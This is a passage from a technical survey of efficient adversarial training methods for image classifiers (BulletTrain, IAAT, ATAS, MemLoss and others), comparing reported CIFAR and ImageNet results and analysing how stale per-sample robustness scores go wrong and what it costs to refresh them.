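Hua and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with ten attack steps, a perturbation limit of 0.031 (about 8/255, the usual limit) and γ = 0.8. They measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD. The computed speed-up in the table comes from the same count of passes as in the worked batch.

| Training method | Steps for robust samples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Computed speed-up | Measured speed-up |
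|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 10 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 1 | 1 |
| TRADES with BulletTrain | 2 | 85.89% | 56.35% | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| TRADES with BulletTrain | 0 | 87.50% | 52.10% | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| MART | 10 | 84.17% | 57.39% | 1 | 1 |
| MART with BulletTrain | 2 | 86.60% | 58.74% | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| MART with BulletTrain | 1 | 87.12% | 58.11% | 2.5 | 2.1 |

With two attack steps for robust samples, BulletTrain cut the training time of TRADES from 44.8 hours to about 20 and changed robust accuracy by only 0.26 points. Removing those two steps lowered robust accuracy by over four points, a larger loss than in the MNIST experiment, where Hua and colleagues knew the groups exactly. Part of the difference may arise because the ranking wrongly places some vulnerable samples in the robust group, where they get no attack.

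At a measured speed-up of 3.0, cutting every sample to two steps gave 50.56% robust accuracy, while BulletTrain with three steps for boundary samples and two for robust ones gave 55.93%. If the groups had about the same sizes as before, BulletTrain also averaged about two steps per sample. Five points is a surprisingly large gain from moving so few steps between samples, so other settings, such as the step size, may explain some of it.

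Changing γ between 0.65 and 0.9 had little effect on clean or robust accuracy. In the worked batch, raising γ across this range would increase the robust group from 50 to 69 samples. Moderate errors in $F_R$, whether from inflation or a poor choice of p, should therefore do little harm. Varying the number of steps for robust samples between zero and five had a clearer effect. Fewer steps improved speed and clean accuracy but reduced robust accuracy.

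The agreement with full TRADES training held under longer attacks. Against 100-step PGD with ten restarts, the model trained with BulletTrain reached 54.32% and the one without it 54.33%. With 1,000 steps and five restarts, the figures were 54.41% and 54.49%. However, all of these attacks are versions of PGD, and Hua and colleagues did not use AutoAttack. GAIRAT also did well against PGD before other attacks exposed its weakness.

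### Tests with AutoAttack

Two later papers used BulletTrain with ResNet-18. *Less is More* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared it with its own data-pruning methods. *Accelerating Adversarial Training on Under-Utilized GPU* (Zhan, Wang and Xiong, 2025) used BulletTrain as a starting point for a further speed-up and also applied it to plain adversarial training.

| Data set | Base method | Experiments | AutoAttack without BulletTrain | AutoAttack with BulletTrain | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
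|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | Li and colleagues | 49.06% | 47.93% | +1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | Zhan and colleagues | 48.72% | 48.82% | +1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | Li and colleagues | 46.94% | 43.77% | +4.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | Zhan and colleagues | 46.72% | 45.58% | +1.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | Li and colleagues | 23.39% | 23.85% | +3.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | Zhan and colleagues | 25.13% | 24.74% | +0.5 |
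| CIFAR-100 | MART | Li and colleagues | 22.66% | 21.55% | +2.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain | Zhan and colleagues | 24.62% | 22.22% | +6.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | TRADES | Zhan and colleagues | 14.52% | 13.98% | +2.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Plain | Zhan and colleagues | 16.15% | 12.52% | +4.3 |

BulletTrain loses little robust accuracy with TRADES, an average of 0.3 points over the five comparisons. Neither Hua and colleagues nor Li and colleagues give the spread between runs, so the true loss could be zero. With MART and plain adversarial training, robust accuracy fell in all five comparisons, by 1.1 to 3.6 points. Hua and colleagues reported a gain for MART, but Li and colleagues found none in their experiments, even against PGD.

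The loss function probably explains much of this difference. With TRADES, skipping the attack on a sample removes only the penalty term from its loss, but in plain adversarial training it turns the sample into an ordinary clean one. The more outliers there are, the closer training comes to ordinary training, which would explain why clean accuracy rises and robust accuracy falls most on the two harder data sets.

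Zhan and colleagues' results also include DBAC, a random-selection method that Jung and colleagues proposed in 2023. DBAC attacks a random part of each batch and enlarges that part as training proceeds. With plain adversarial training, it reached 46.32% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 24.26% on CIFAR-100 and 15.28% on Tiny-ImageNet, better than BulletTrain on all three. The comparison is unequal because DBAC attacks 50–100% of the samples, while BulletTrain gives the full attack to only 20–40%. Still, BulletTrain's advantage over random selection remains unproven for plain adversarial training.

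BulletTrain also appears to protect less against perturbations larger than those in training. Li and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 models with PGD at half and at twice the usual perturbation limit. At half the limit, BulletTrain raised the robust accuracy of TRADES from 69.17% to 70.24%. At twice the limit, it lowered robust accuracy from 19.43% to 16.05% for TRADES and from 19.52% to 13.33% for MART. One would expect these drops if the model stops enlarging a sample's margin once the sample withstands the usual attack.

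BulletTrain can be combined with data pruning, which shrinks the training set. One of Li and colleagues' pruning methods selects 30% of CIFAR-10 every 20 epochs so that the adversarial gradients of the selected samples match those of the full set. With TRADES, this method gave 42.19% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a threefold speed-up. Adding BulletTrain raised the speed-up to 4.8 times and lowered robust accuracy to 41.94%. Most of the accuracy loss relative to full training came from the pruning.

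### When fewer steps save no time

Li and colleagues found that BulletTrain made TRADES training 2.2 times as fast on CIFAR-10, in line with the original paper. But in experiments by Zhan and colleagues, training with BulletTrain took 15% longer than TRADES and 7% longer than plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and 24–27% longer on the other two image data sets.

The reason is the hardware. Every attack call has a fixed overhead, such as launching computations and allocating memory. If the batch is too small to keep the processor busy, this overhead dominates, and attacking a third of the batch takes as long as attacking all of it. Zhan and colleagues measured how many batches of 128 a single ten-step attack can process before its running time starts to grow. The limit was six batches for ResNet-18 on their four powerful graphics processors, but only an eighth of a batch for a wide network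 on one weaker processor. In the second case, every sample removed from the attack saves time. Hua and colleagues used a wide network on one processor, so their setup was probably much closer to the second case. Their speed-up formula gives the reduction in computation, and running time falls by as much only when the processor is fully occupied.

Zhan and colleagues' AttackRider uses the idle capacity by collecting the boundary samples of several batches and attacking them in one call. It then shuffles all the samples, divides them into batches of the original size and updates the model on each in turn. Applied to BulletTrain with TRADES on CIFAR-10, it attacked about eight batches at a time and cut training time by a factor of 3.45, while AutoAttack accuracy fell from 48.82% to 48.50%. When they applied AttackRider to TRADES without BulletTrain, training took almost the same time and accuracy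 was 48.82%. For plain adversarial training, AttackRider without BulletTrain trained faster and produced a more robust model.

Collecting batches also means that the model trains on some outdated adversarial examples. With eight batches per call, the last batch's examples are seven weight updates old when they are used. When Zhan and colleagues increased the number to about 22, which made the oldest examples about 21 updates old, AutoAttack accuracy for BulletTrain with TRADES fell by 1.6 points to 47.27%. A per-sample record on CIFAR-10 is typically 391 updates old, but it is only used to guide a new attack.

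## Methods that keep a memory for each sample

Unlike BulletTrain, several methods carry something over for every sample from one epoch to the next. They store anything from a single number to a whole altered image, and their memory needs differ accordingly:

| Stored for each sample | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| One number | 0.2 MB | 5 MB |
| One probability per class | 2 MB | 5 GB |
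| One perturbation, gradient or altered image | 614 MB | 771 GB |

These sizes assume 32-bit numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, so a perturbation consists of 3,072 numbers. A graphics processor can easily hold the 614 MB needed for CIFAR-10, so memory only becomes a problem with larger data sets such as ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million training images that networks usually process at 224 × 224 pixels.

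### Averaged predictions under attack

The published method closest to a running average of attack outcomes is a fast training method by Liu and colleagues. After attacking a sample, their code blends the model's class probabilities on the attacked image, p(x′), into a stored average $\tilde t$. It then mixes this average with the correct label to get a training target t:

$$\tilde t\leftarrow\beta\,\tilde t+(1-\beta)\,p(x'),\qquad t=\lambda\,\mathbf{1}_y+(1-\lambda)\,\tilde t$$

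The vector $\mathbf{1}_y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. The defaults are β = 0.9 and λ = 0.1. Liu and colleagues call these parameters ρ and β, respectively.

The model trains on the attacked image, but with t in place of the label. If the correct class keeps an average probability of 0.9 under attack, the target for that class is 0.91, close to the ordinary label of 1. If it keeps only 0.3, the target is 0.37, and training no longer pushes the model toward certainty. Lee and colleagues' method, which softens the labels of hard samples, has much the same effect. In both cases, the sample gets the same attack as any other.

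Besides reducing noise, a high smoothing parameter β slows the memorization of hard samples. Suppose the model matches its target exactly in every epoch. Substituting the target into the update shows that the distance between the correct class's average and 1 is then multiplied by 1 − λ(1 − β) each epoch, so it shrinks by 1% per epoch with the default settings. Over 33 epochs, the average of the hard sample above would rise from 0.3 to 0.50. With β = 0.5, it would rise to 0.87. Liu and colleagues do not report testing β, but they varied λ and found that lower values narrowed the gap between training and test robustness.

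They applied the method to a wide 34-layer network on CIFAR-10, using one-step ATTA to make the adversarial examples and ordinary labels for the first five epochs:

| Training method | Epochs | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ATTA | 38 | 44.48% |
| ATTA with weights from the current prediction | 38 | 46.15% |
| ATTA with averaged targets | 38 | 51.17% |
| Strongest fast method in the comparison | 100 | 51.12% |

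Averaged targets raised robust accuracy by 6.7 percentage points over ATTA and matched the strongest competitor's robust accuracy with about a quarter of the training time. But the figures for ATTA and the competitor come from the RobustBench leaderboard, so other differences in the training code may account for part of the gain.

The variant with weights keeps no history of predictions. It multiplies each sample's loss by the model's current probability for the correct class on the attacked image, so hard samples count less. It gained only 1.7 points. The label variant's larger gain may not be entirely due to its average of past predictions, because changing labels may work better than changing weights.

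Liu and colleagues also reran an earlier method, self-adaptive training, which does turn a stored average into an importance score. It averages the model's predictions on the *unaltered* image, uses the result as a target, and weights each sample by the largest probability in that target. In their 200-epoch run, which used equal weights for the first 90 epochs, the easiest tenth of samples had weights close to 1 and the hardest tenth about 0.4.

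One could combine the two methods by averaging the model's predictions on each sample's attacked images and using the average for the correct class as the sample's weight. This would require storing only one number per sample, but it would not reduce the number of attacks that must be computed.

### A perturbation limit for each sample

In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) store a single number for each sample, its perturbation limit $\varepsilon_i$, and base it on whether attacks succeed. They argue that the usual limit of 8 is unnecessarily small for some CIFAR-10 images and too large for others, since an allowed change can make a bird look like a deer. Their method is called IAAT.

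The algorithm adjusts each sample's limit once per epoch. It first attacks the sample with a slightly larger limit, $\varepsilon_i+\Delta$, which becomes the target if the model withstands the attack. Otherwise it attacks again with $\varepsilon_i$. If the model withstands this second attack, the limit stays the same, and if not, the target is $\varepsilon_i-\Delta$. The new limit is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the target. On CIFAR-10, Δ is 1.9.

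This looks like an exponential moving average with β = 0.9, but it doesn't behave like one. The proposal always depends on the stored limit, so the formula simplifies to a fixed step:

$$0.9\,\varepsilon_i+0.1\,(\varepsilon_i\pm\Delta)=\varepsilon_i\pm 0.1\,\Delta$$

In each epoch, the limit rises by 0.19, falls by 0.19 or stays the same. It is therefore a running total of attack outcomes that gives old outcomes the same weight as recent ones. Errors still correct themselves, because a limit that is too high makes the next attacks succeed, which lowers it.

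The correction is slow, so one chance outcome has little effect. A limit that starts at 8 needs at least 16 epochs to reach 11, roughly where the average over all samples settled, and about 42 epochs to reach zero. Balaji and colleagues don't report a test of either the factor of 0.1 or Δ. The speed depends on the product of the two, but Δ also sets the width of the range in which the limit stays the same.

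IAAT takes more computation than ordinary adversarial training. With ten-step attacks, the one or two attacks that choose the limit add 10 or 20 steps to the 10 for the training attack itself, so each sample needs roughly 21 to 31 passes instead of 11. Balaji and colleagues also describe in words a simpler rule, which raises or lowers the limit according to the outcome of the training attack and so would need no extra attacks.

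The main benefit is higher accuracy on unaltered images. The robust accuracies below are for 1,000-step PGD with a limit of 8 on the CIFAR data sets and 16 on ImageNet:

| Data set and network | Clean accuracy, fixed limit | Clean accuracy, IAAT | Robust accuracy, fixed limit | Robust accuracy, IAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.20% | 87.26% | 42.36% | 41.16% |
| CIFAR-10, wide network | 86.85% | 91.34% | 44.84% | 46.54% |
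| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.11% | 63.90% | 19.91% | 17.11% |
| CIFAR-100, wide network | 59.58% | 68.80% | 25.49% | 24.36% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50.99% | 62.71% | 35.82% | 22.72% |

(For the wide network on CIFAR-10, the paper gives a clean accuracy of 91.34% in one place and 90.67% in two others.)

A lower limit for all samples would also raise clean accuracy and reduce robustness, so Balaji and colleagues compared IAAT with models trained at fixed limits from 1 to 8. IAAT gave a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than any of them. On ImageNet, IAAT was more robust than training with a fixed limit of 16 when the test attack was weak (61.52% compared with 50.89% at a limit of 4) and much less robust at the full limit. They did not test IAAT with the limits shuffled among the samples, which would show whether each sample's own history matters or just the mixture of limits.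 They also used only versions of PGD as attacks.

The stored limits seem to measure vulnerability. Images with small limits often looked ambiguous. Liu and colleagues reran the method and found a correlation of 0.844 between a sample's limit and its rank by average adversarial loss, with smaller limits for harder samples. A single number per sample, changed only in small fixed steps, can therefore reproduce much of the ranking by average loss.

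The limits are less reliable early in training. An untrained model's predictions are random, so attacks succeed on almost every sample and the limits shrink for reasons that have little to do with the samples themselves. Balaji and colleagues therefore use a fixed limit for the first 5 or 10 epochs on the CIFAR data sets. Without this warm-up, robust accuracy fell from 41.16% to 38.08% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and from 24.36% to 13.71% for the wide network on CIFAR-100, while clean accuracy rose by 2.4 and 6.7 points.

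The 2021 survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* describes two other methods that set a separate perturbation limit for each sample. MMA, which Ding and colleagues developed in parallel with IAAT, estimates each sample's margin from the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and trains the model to enlarge that margin. Customized Adversarial Training, a later method, also softens the labels.

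### Averaged gradient norms

In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) store a running average of how steeply the loss changes around each sample. Their method, ATAS, uses this average to prevent catastrophic overfitting, in which a model trained with single-step attacks suddenly loses nearly all its robustness against PGD while its accuracy against the single-step attack rises sharply.

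They found that samples with large gradients tend to cause this collapse. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by average gradient norm and trained networks on different parts of the ranking. As they increased the step size of the attack, the networks trained on images with large gradients collapsed first. Smaller steps prevent the collapse but also weaken the attack, so ATAS takes small steps only where the gradient is large:

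$$v_i\leftarrow\beta v_i+(1-\beta)\,\Vert\nabla_x L\Vert_2^2,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\gamma}{c+\sqrt{v_i}}$$

The code computes the gradient at the attack's starting point, updates the average $v_i$ and then takes a single step of size $\alpha_i$. On CIFAR-10, c is 0.01 and the maximum step size, γ/c, is 16/255. A sample with a steady gradient norm of 0.01 gets a step of 8/255, and one with a norm of 0.03 gets a step of 4/255.

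With β = 0.5, half of the average comes from the current gradient, which the attack must compute anyway, so the history only steadies the step size and doesn't save any computation. The average starts at zero without a bias correction, but this hardly matters when β is this low. The sample that should get a step of 8 gets 9.4 in the first epoch and 8.3 in the third.

ATAS also starts each attack from the perturbation of the previous epoch, as ATTA does. These are the results on CIFAR-10 after 30 epochs for the single-step methods:

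| Training method | AutoAttack, ResNet-18 | Hours | AutoAttack, wide network | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD | 45.97% | 1.23 | 51.27% | 8.49 |
| One step from a random start | 42.95% | 0.22 | 0.00% | 1.67 |
| ATTA | 42.51% | 0.30 | 46.84% | 1.70 |
| ATAS | 45.38% | 0.30 | 48.72% | 1.63 |

With ResNet-18, ATAS came within 0.6 points of ten-step training and took a quarter of the time. With the wide network, it was 2.6 points behind but five times as fast. It also beat ATTA on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet by 0.6 to 1.6 points under AutoAttack at the main perturbation limits.

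Huang and colleagues treat ATAS's lead over ATTA as proof that adaptive steps help, since the two methods differ only in step size, but part of the lead may come from ATAS's larger average step. ATTA used a fixed step of 4 in these runs, while ATAS averaged 9.3 in one of their experiments, and larger steps made ATTA more robust too, up to the point of collapse. More convincing evidence for adaptive steps is that ATTA collapsed with a fixed step of 8, while ATAS, with its average of 9.3, did not.

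They tested different values of γ and c but kept β at 0.5 throughout. They describe β as a factor that stabilizes the step size, and *SORA* (2026), a later paper on fast attacks, repeats this description. AutoAttack accuracy stayed between 45.20% and 45.60% when they changed γ by a quarter in either direction, and between 45.01% and 45.52% when they varied c from 0.005 to 0.04. Since the step size has so little effect on accuracy, β probably doesn't have much effect either.

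β does appear in their convergence analysis, which compares upper bounds on the error of adaptive and fixed steps. When training is long, the part of the bound that concerns the attack is larger for fixed steps by the factor

$$(1-\beta)^{1/4}\;\frac{\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i G_i^2}}{\frac1n\sum_i G_i}$$

where $G_i$ is the largest gradient norm of sample i. The fraction is at least 1 and grows when a few samples have much larger gradients than the rest. The first factor is below 1 and shrinks as β rises. It is 0.84 for β = 0.5 and 0.56 for β = 0.9.

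Huang and colleagues print the reciprocal of this first factor and conclude that adaptive steps always have the better bound, but dividing their two bounds gives the version above, which is about 1 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the usual limit. The theory therefore predicts no clear advantage there, and it favors a β of zero because it leaves out the benefit of reducing noise. The proof also assumes a loss that is convex in the weights and concave in the inputs, which is not true of neural networks, so the experiments are better evidence for ATAS.

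Huang and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 images into ten groups by gradient norm and tracked three of them. After the warm-up, each group's average norm and step size stayed fairly stable, apart from sudden changes when the code reset the stored perturbations. They conclude that the gradient norm depends more on the image than on the stage of training. If so, a fixed table of norms from an earlier run might replace the memory, unless the norms of individual images change in ways that the group averages don't show.

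### Stored perturbations and gradients

ATAS and ATTA need far more memory for the perturbations than ATAS needs for its averages. To avoid reading perturbations from disk during training on ImageNet, Huang and colleagues shrank each one from 224 × 224 to 32 × 32 pixels before storing it and enlarged it again in the next epoch. This reduced the memory from 771 GB to about 16 GB. With ResNet-50, ATTA still reached 45.00% accuracy under AutoAttack and ATAS 46.01%, compared with 43.58% for single-step training from a random start. A coarse version of the old perturbation is evidently still a useful starting point.

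Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge*, also start each attack using information from the sample's earlier attacks, but they use gradients from all earlier epochs. They found that during single-step training, the attack success rate dropped sharply at the same time as the model's robustness against PGD. Training with two PGD steps avoided both drops. Since the first step gives the second a better starting point, they looked for a way to get such a starting point without the extra step.

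Their solution accumulates a sample's past gradients with momentum, so that the starting point reflects the directions of many earlier attacks. The full method, FGSM-PGK, weights past gradients according to the quality of the adversarial examples from that time. The attack record thus affects how much an old gradient counts, but all samples count equally. Storing one gradient per sample takes as much space as storing one perturbation per sample, which is 614 MB for CIFAR-10.

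FGSM-PGK also penalizes the squared difference between the model's predictions at the starting point and at the end of the attack, and it averages the model's weights over training. Jia and colleagues found that plain averaging helped only a little because some of the earlier models had lost their robustness, so they vary the decay rate during training. A running average of attack outcomes has the same weakness if it includes epochs in which the attack was failing. During catastrophic overfitting, the single-step attack rarely succeeds, so the average would make almost every sample look robust when the model is most vulnerable.

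The FGSM-PGK paper reports that the method prevents catastrophic overfitting and outperforms other fast methods on four data sets. The method changes several things at once, so this result alone does not show how much the stored gradients help.

### Stored adversarial examples

Adversarial examples from earlier epochs can also serve as additional training data. Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) argue in *MemLoss* that a model may forget how to classify an old example while it adapts to a new one. They illustrate this with a small network that separates points in a plane. Training on the examples from epoch 116 shifted the network's decision boundary, and it made more errors on those from epoch 115.

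MemLoss adds a term for the examples from the last K epochs to the loss of another training method. In epoch n, the term is

$$\sum_{k=n-K}^{n-1} b_k\,\bigl(1-p_y(x'_k)\bigr)\sum_j p_j(x)\log\frac{p_j(x)}{p_j(x'_k)}$$

where $x'_k$ is the sample's adversarial example from epoch k and $b_k$ is a constant. The inner sum is the prediction gap between the unaltered image and the old adversarial example. The factor in front of it is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability on that example. If the probability is 0.2, the old example counts eight times as much as it would at 0.9, for the same prediction gap.

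The code computes this factor by evaluating the old example with the *current* model, so it doesn't measure a sample's past importance or how earlier attacks turned out. MemLoss adds little computation, about one pass per sample on top of the 12 that TRADES needs with a ten-step attack.

Mahdi and colleagues combined MemLoss with TRADES and with HAT, a method that tries to avoid unnecessarily large margins. All results are for ResNet-18 networks and AutoAttack:

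| Data set | Base method | Robust accuracy without MemLoss | Robust accuracy with MemLoss | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 48.84% | 49.79% | +0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | HAT | 47.41% | 49.24% | +1.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 21.98% | 24.24% | +2.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | HAT | 21.74% | 22.76% | +3.85 |
| SVHN | TRADES | 49.65% | 51.58% | −0.39 |
| SVHN | HAT | 51.13% | 51.71% | −0.39 |

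Robust accuracy rose in all six comparisons, by 1.4 points on average. The gains on CIFAR-10 with TRADES were similar under 40-step PGD with five restarts (51.72% to 52.97%) and CW (49.90% to 50.89%), so they don't depend on one type of attack. Mahdi and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint by its robustness on the test set, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic but shouldn't favor MemLoss.

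The contribution of the weighting is less clear. Without the factor $1-p_y$, AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.60% instead of 48.87%, and clean accuracy was 83.54% instead of 84.52%. The two versions also used different constants in the loss, so even this small difference may not come from the factor.

All the main experiments use K = 1, so the memory goes back only one epoch. Mahdi and colleagues report that this worked better than larger values and needs less memory, since each additional epoch adds 614 MB for CIFAR-10. Older adversarial examples apparently added little to the most recent ones.

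*AT-AER* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) filters the adversarial examples from earlier training and reuses the selected ones to cover more directions of attack. It reports that the final model's performance was within 1% of the best checkpoint's on three data sets, so robust overfitting almost disappeared. But the method also uses new schedules for the learning rate, weight decay and attack strength, and averages the model's weights. Any of these changes could reduce overfitting, so the result is weak evidence that reusing examples helps.

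### Estimating importance or reusing the attack

Of these methods, IAAT most directly estimates importance from past attack outcomes. The limit it stores for each sample summarizes many successes and failures and determines how strong an attack the sample gets. The averaged targets of Liu and colleagues also depend on past outcomes, but they express importance only indirectly, through softer labels. Self-adaptive training computes an explicit importance weight, but from predictions on unaltered images. ATAS adapts the attack to each sample using gradients, half of them from the current epoch.

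ATTA and FGSM-PGK carry over a perturbation or gradients from earlier attacks to make the next attack stronger, and they treat all samples as equally important. MemLoss and AT-AER reuse whole adversarial examples as training data, and MemLoss computes its weights from the current model.

None of these methods uses its memory to decide which samples to attack less, but IAAT could with a small change. A sample with a stored limit of 12 has probably withstood many attacks stronger than the standard one, so IAAT could attack it with two steps instead of ten, or skip it in some epochs. The simpler update rule, which needs no extra attacks, would keep the limits current for all samples that still get a full attack. But a skipped sample would keep its old limit even if the model had since become vulnerable to attacks on it.

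## How old scores go wrong and how they are refreshed

A scheme that skips attacks on samples with low scores also loses the information that could correct those scores. If a score is too low, the code rarely attacks the sample, so the error persists. Scores that are too high get corrected, because the code attacks those samples in every epoch and each failed attack lowers the score. Errors therefore accumulate among the low-scoring samples, which the scheme treats as safe.

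### A sample that becomes vulnerable at epoch 20

In a hypothetical example, a sample has a score of 0.05, and every attack on it succeeds from epoch 20 on. With β = 0.9, its score after m successful attacks is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9^m. One version of the code attacks every sample in every epoch. The other attacks samples with scores above 0.5 in every epoch and the rest in every tenth epoch, starting with epoch 20.

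| After epoch | Score with an attack every epoch | Score with one attack in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| 26 | 0.546 | 0.145 |
| 30 | 0.702 | 0.231 |
| 40 | 0.896 | 0.307 |
| 60 | 0.987 | 0.439 |
| 70 | 0.996 | 0.495 |
| 80 | 0.998 | 0.546 |

The score rises above 0.5 after seven successful attacks. The first version reaches that point at epoch 26 and the second at epoch 80, so in a 100-epoch run the second version attacks the sample regularly only in the last 20 epochs. If the second version instead attacks each low-scoring sample with a probability of one in ten per epoch, there is a 29% chance that the score never passes 0.5 before the run ends.

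Scores for borderline samples take longer to correct. If attacks break a sample 60% of the time, its expected score passes 0.5 only after 17 attacks, which would take longer than the whole run at one attack every ten epochs. By contrast, a sample with a score of 0.95 that suddenly becomes robust drops below 0.5 after seven failed attacks in seven epochs.

### Stale losses in ordinary training

The most direct measurements of stale scores come from training without attacks. *Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers* (Jiang, Wong and colleagues, 2019) introduced Selective-Backprop, which computes the current loss of every sample but runs the backward pass only on some of them. It is more likely to select a sample the higher that sample's loss ranks among recent losses. A variant, Stale-SB, computes the losses for selection only every second or third epoch and reuses them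 in between. The table gives the speed-up over ordinary training in the time needed to come within 10%, 20% or 40% of ordinary training's final error.

| Data set | Method | Within 10% | Within 20% | Within 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Selective-Backprop | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| | Stale-SB | – | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Selective-Backprop | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| | Stale-SB | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
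| SVHN | Selective-Backprop | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| | Stale-SB | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5.0 |

With a refresh every third epoch, Stale-SB reached the targets 26% faster on average than Selective-Backprop. It has no entry for the strictest target on CIFAR-10, presumably because it never reached that target. Losses that are one or two epochs old therefore seem good enough for fast progress, but using them may lower final accuracy somewhat. Stale-SB recomputes the loss of every sample at each refresh, including those it didn't select, so it tests only the effect of the scores' age and not the feedback loop.

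Jiang and colleagues also tried an exponentially weighted average of past losses and found it no better than reusing the latest loss, though they give no figures. This is perhaps only weak evidence against a running average, because attack outcomes, recorded as success or failure, are much noisier than losses on unaltered images and so gain more from averaging.

There is some evidence that ignoring a sample makes its score less reliable. Jiang and colleagues cite a warning by Geoffrey Hinton that easy examples can develop large gradients while training ignores them. They tracked five CIFAR-10 images, whose selection probabilities fluctuated more under selective training than under ordinary training. After the first drop in the learning rate, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) removed the samples that the model predicted with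 high confidence and found much less change. The loss rose by 0.01 for samples that had only recently become high-confidence. Weight updates are smaller after a learning-rate drop, which may explain part of the difference. Neither experiment shows whether the ignored samples remained robust to attack.

### When earlier outcomes mislead

Scores are least reliable early in training, when the weights change fastest. A drop in the learning rate can also make them outdated. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) lowered the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150 of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first drop. If training images also become more robust at that point, many stored scores are suddenly too high. The code then wastes some attacks until the scores come down, but it doesn't neglect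 vulnerable samples.

Robust accuracy on test images then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. Rice and colleagues call this decline robust overfitting, because it happens while the loss on attacked training samples keeps falling. They also found it on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and when training with TRADES. Lowering the learning rate gradually made the curves smoother but didn't prevent the decline.

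Robust overfitting still appears in recent work. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows the same peak and decline for ResNet-18 and presents a reformulated training objective that avoids it. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the decline is more severe at larger perturbation limits. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), Muon, a newer algorithm for updating the weights, made the model robust in fewer epochs but didn't eliminate robust overfitting.

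Robust overfitting makes the scores a poor guide to how the model handles new images, even though they remain accurate for the training samples, which do become harder to attack. Late in a long run, most scores could be close to zero while robustness on new images is falling. Fresh attacks on the training samples would not reveal this, because they would fail too. The experimenter has to attack images that the model doesn't train on and keep the checkpoint that withstands these attacks best. Rice and colleagues found that no other single remedy was significantly better than stopping early in this way.

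### How weak attacks record false safety

A score can also be wrong because the attack was too weak. This happens in catastrophic overfitting, where models trained with single-step attacks suddenly lose their robustness. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes this loss to the few directions that a single-step attack explores.

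In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved checkpoints during such a collapse on CIFAR-10. Within 100 batches, robust accuracy against a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy against a three-step attack rose to 86%, so an average of three-step outcomes would have made the model look safer. With β = 0.9, a score of 0.5 falls below 0.2 after nine failed three-step attacks, even if a ten-step attack would break the sample every time.

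Pan followed 1,000 validation images and found that those with small margins on the unaltered image tended to fail first. The order of failure partly repeated in a second training run, with a rank correlation of 0.48. A margin measured before the collapse therefore gives some indication of which samples are at risk.

Pan's remedy resets the model's weights to a running average of earlier weights when robust accuracy on validation images falls more than eight percentage points below its best value. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs without this rule collapsed. All four runs with it stayed robust, but the rule triggered a reset in only one of them. That run ended with 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 7.94% when the threshold was ten points and the reset came an epoch later. A scheme that stores scores would also have to discard the outcomes recorded during the collapse, because they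 came from weights the model no longer uses.

The feedback from weak attacks in BulletTrain can also affect per-sample scores. If a two-step attack never breaks a sample but a ten-step attack always does, the sample's score approaches zero once the code switches it to the two-step attack. The code should therefore update scores only after full attacks, or at least treat a failed weak attack as missing information.

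### What it costs to keep scores current

The table compares several remedies for a hypothetical 100-epoch run. The code attacks half of the samples with ten steps and trains on the rest unaltered, which takes an average of 6 passes per sample, compared with 11 for full adversarial training. The speed-ups are calculated from these counts, so they are upper bounds on the time saved.

| Remedy | Passes per sample | Computed speed-up |
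|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 1.83 |
| Attack all samples in the first 10 epochs | 6.5 | 1.69 |
| Attack all samples in the first 65 epochs | 9.25 | 1.19 |
| Attack all samples in every tenth epoch | 6.5 | 1.69 |
| Attack all samples in every third epoch | 7.67 | 1.43 |
| Attack each low-scoring sample with a probability of at least 10% | 6.5 | 1.69 |
| Lower β after a drop in the learning rate | 6.0 | 1.83 |
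| Check every sample with one forward pass | 6.33 | 1.74 |

A ten-epoch warm-up, during which the code treats all samples equally, removes little of the saving, but one as long as VIR's, which takes up 65% of training, would remove most of it. A warm-up also doesn't help with samples that become vulnerable after it ends.

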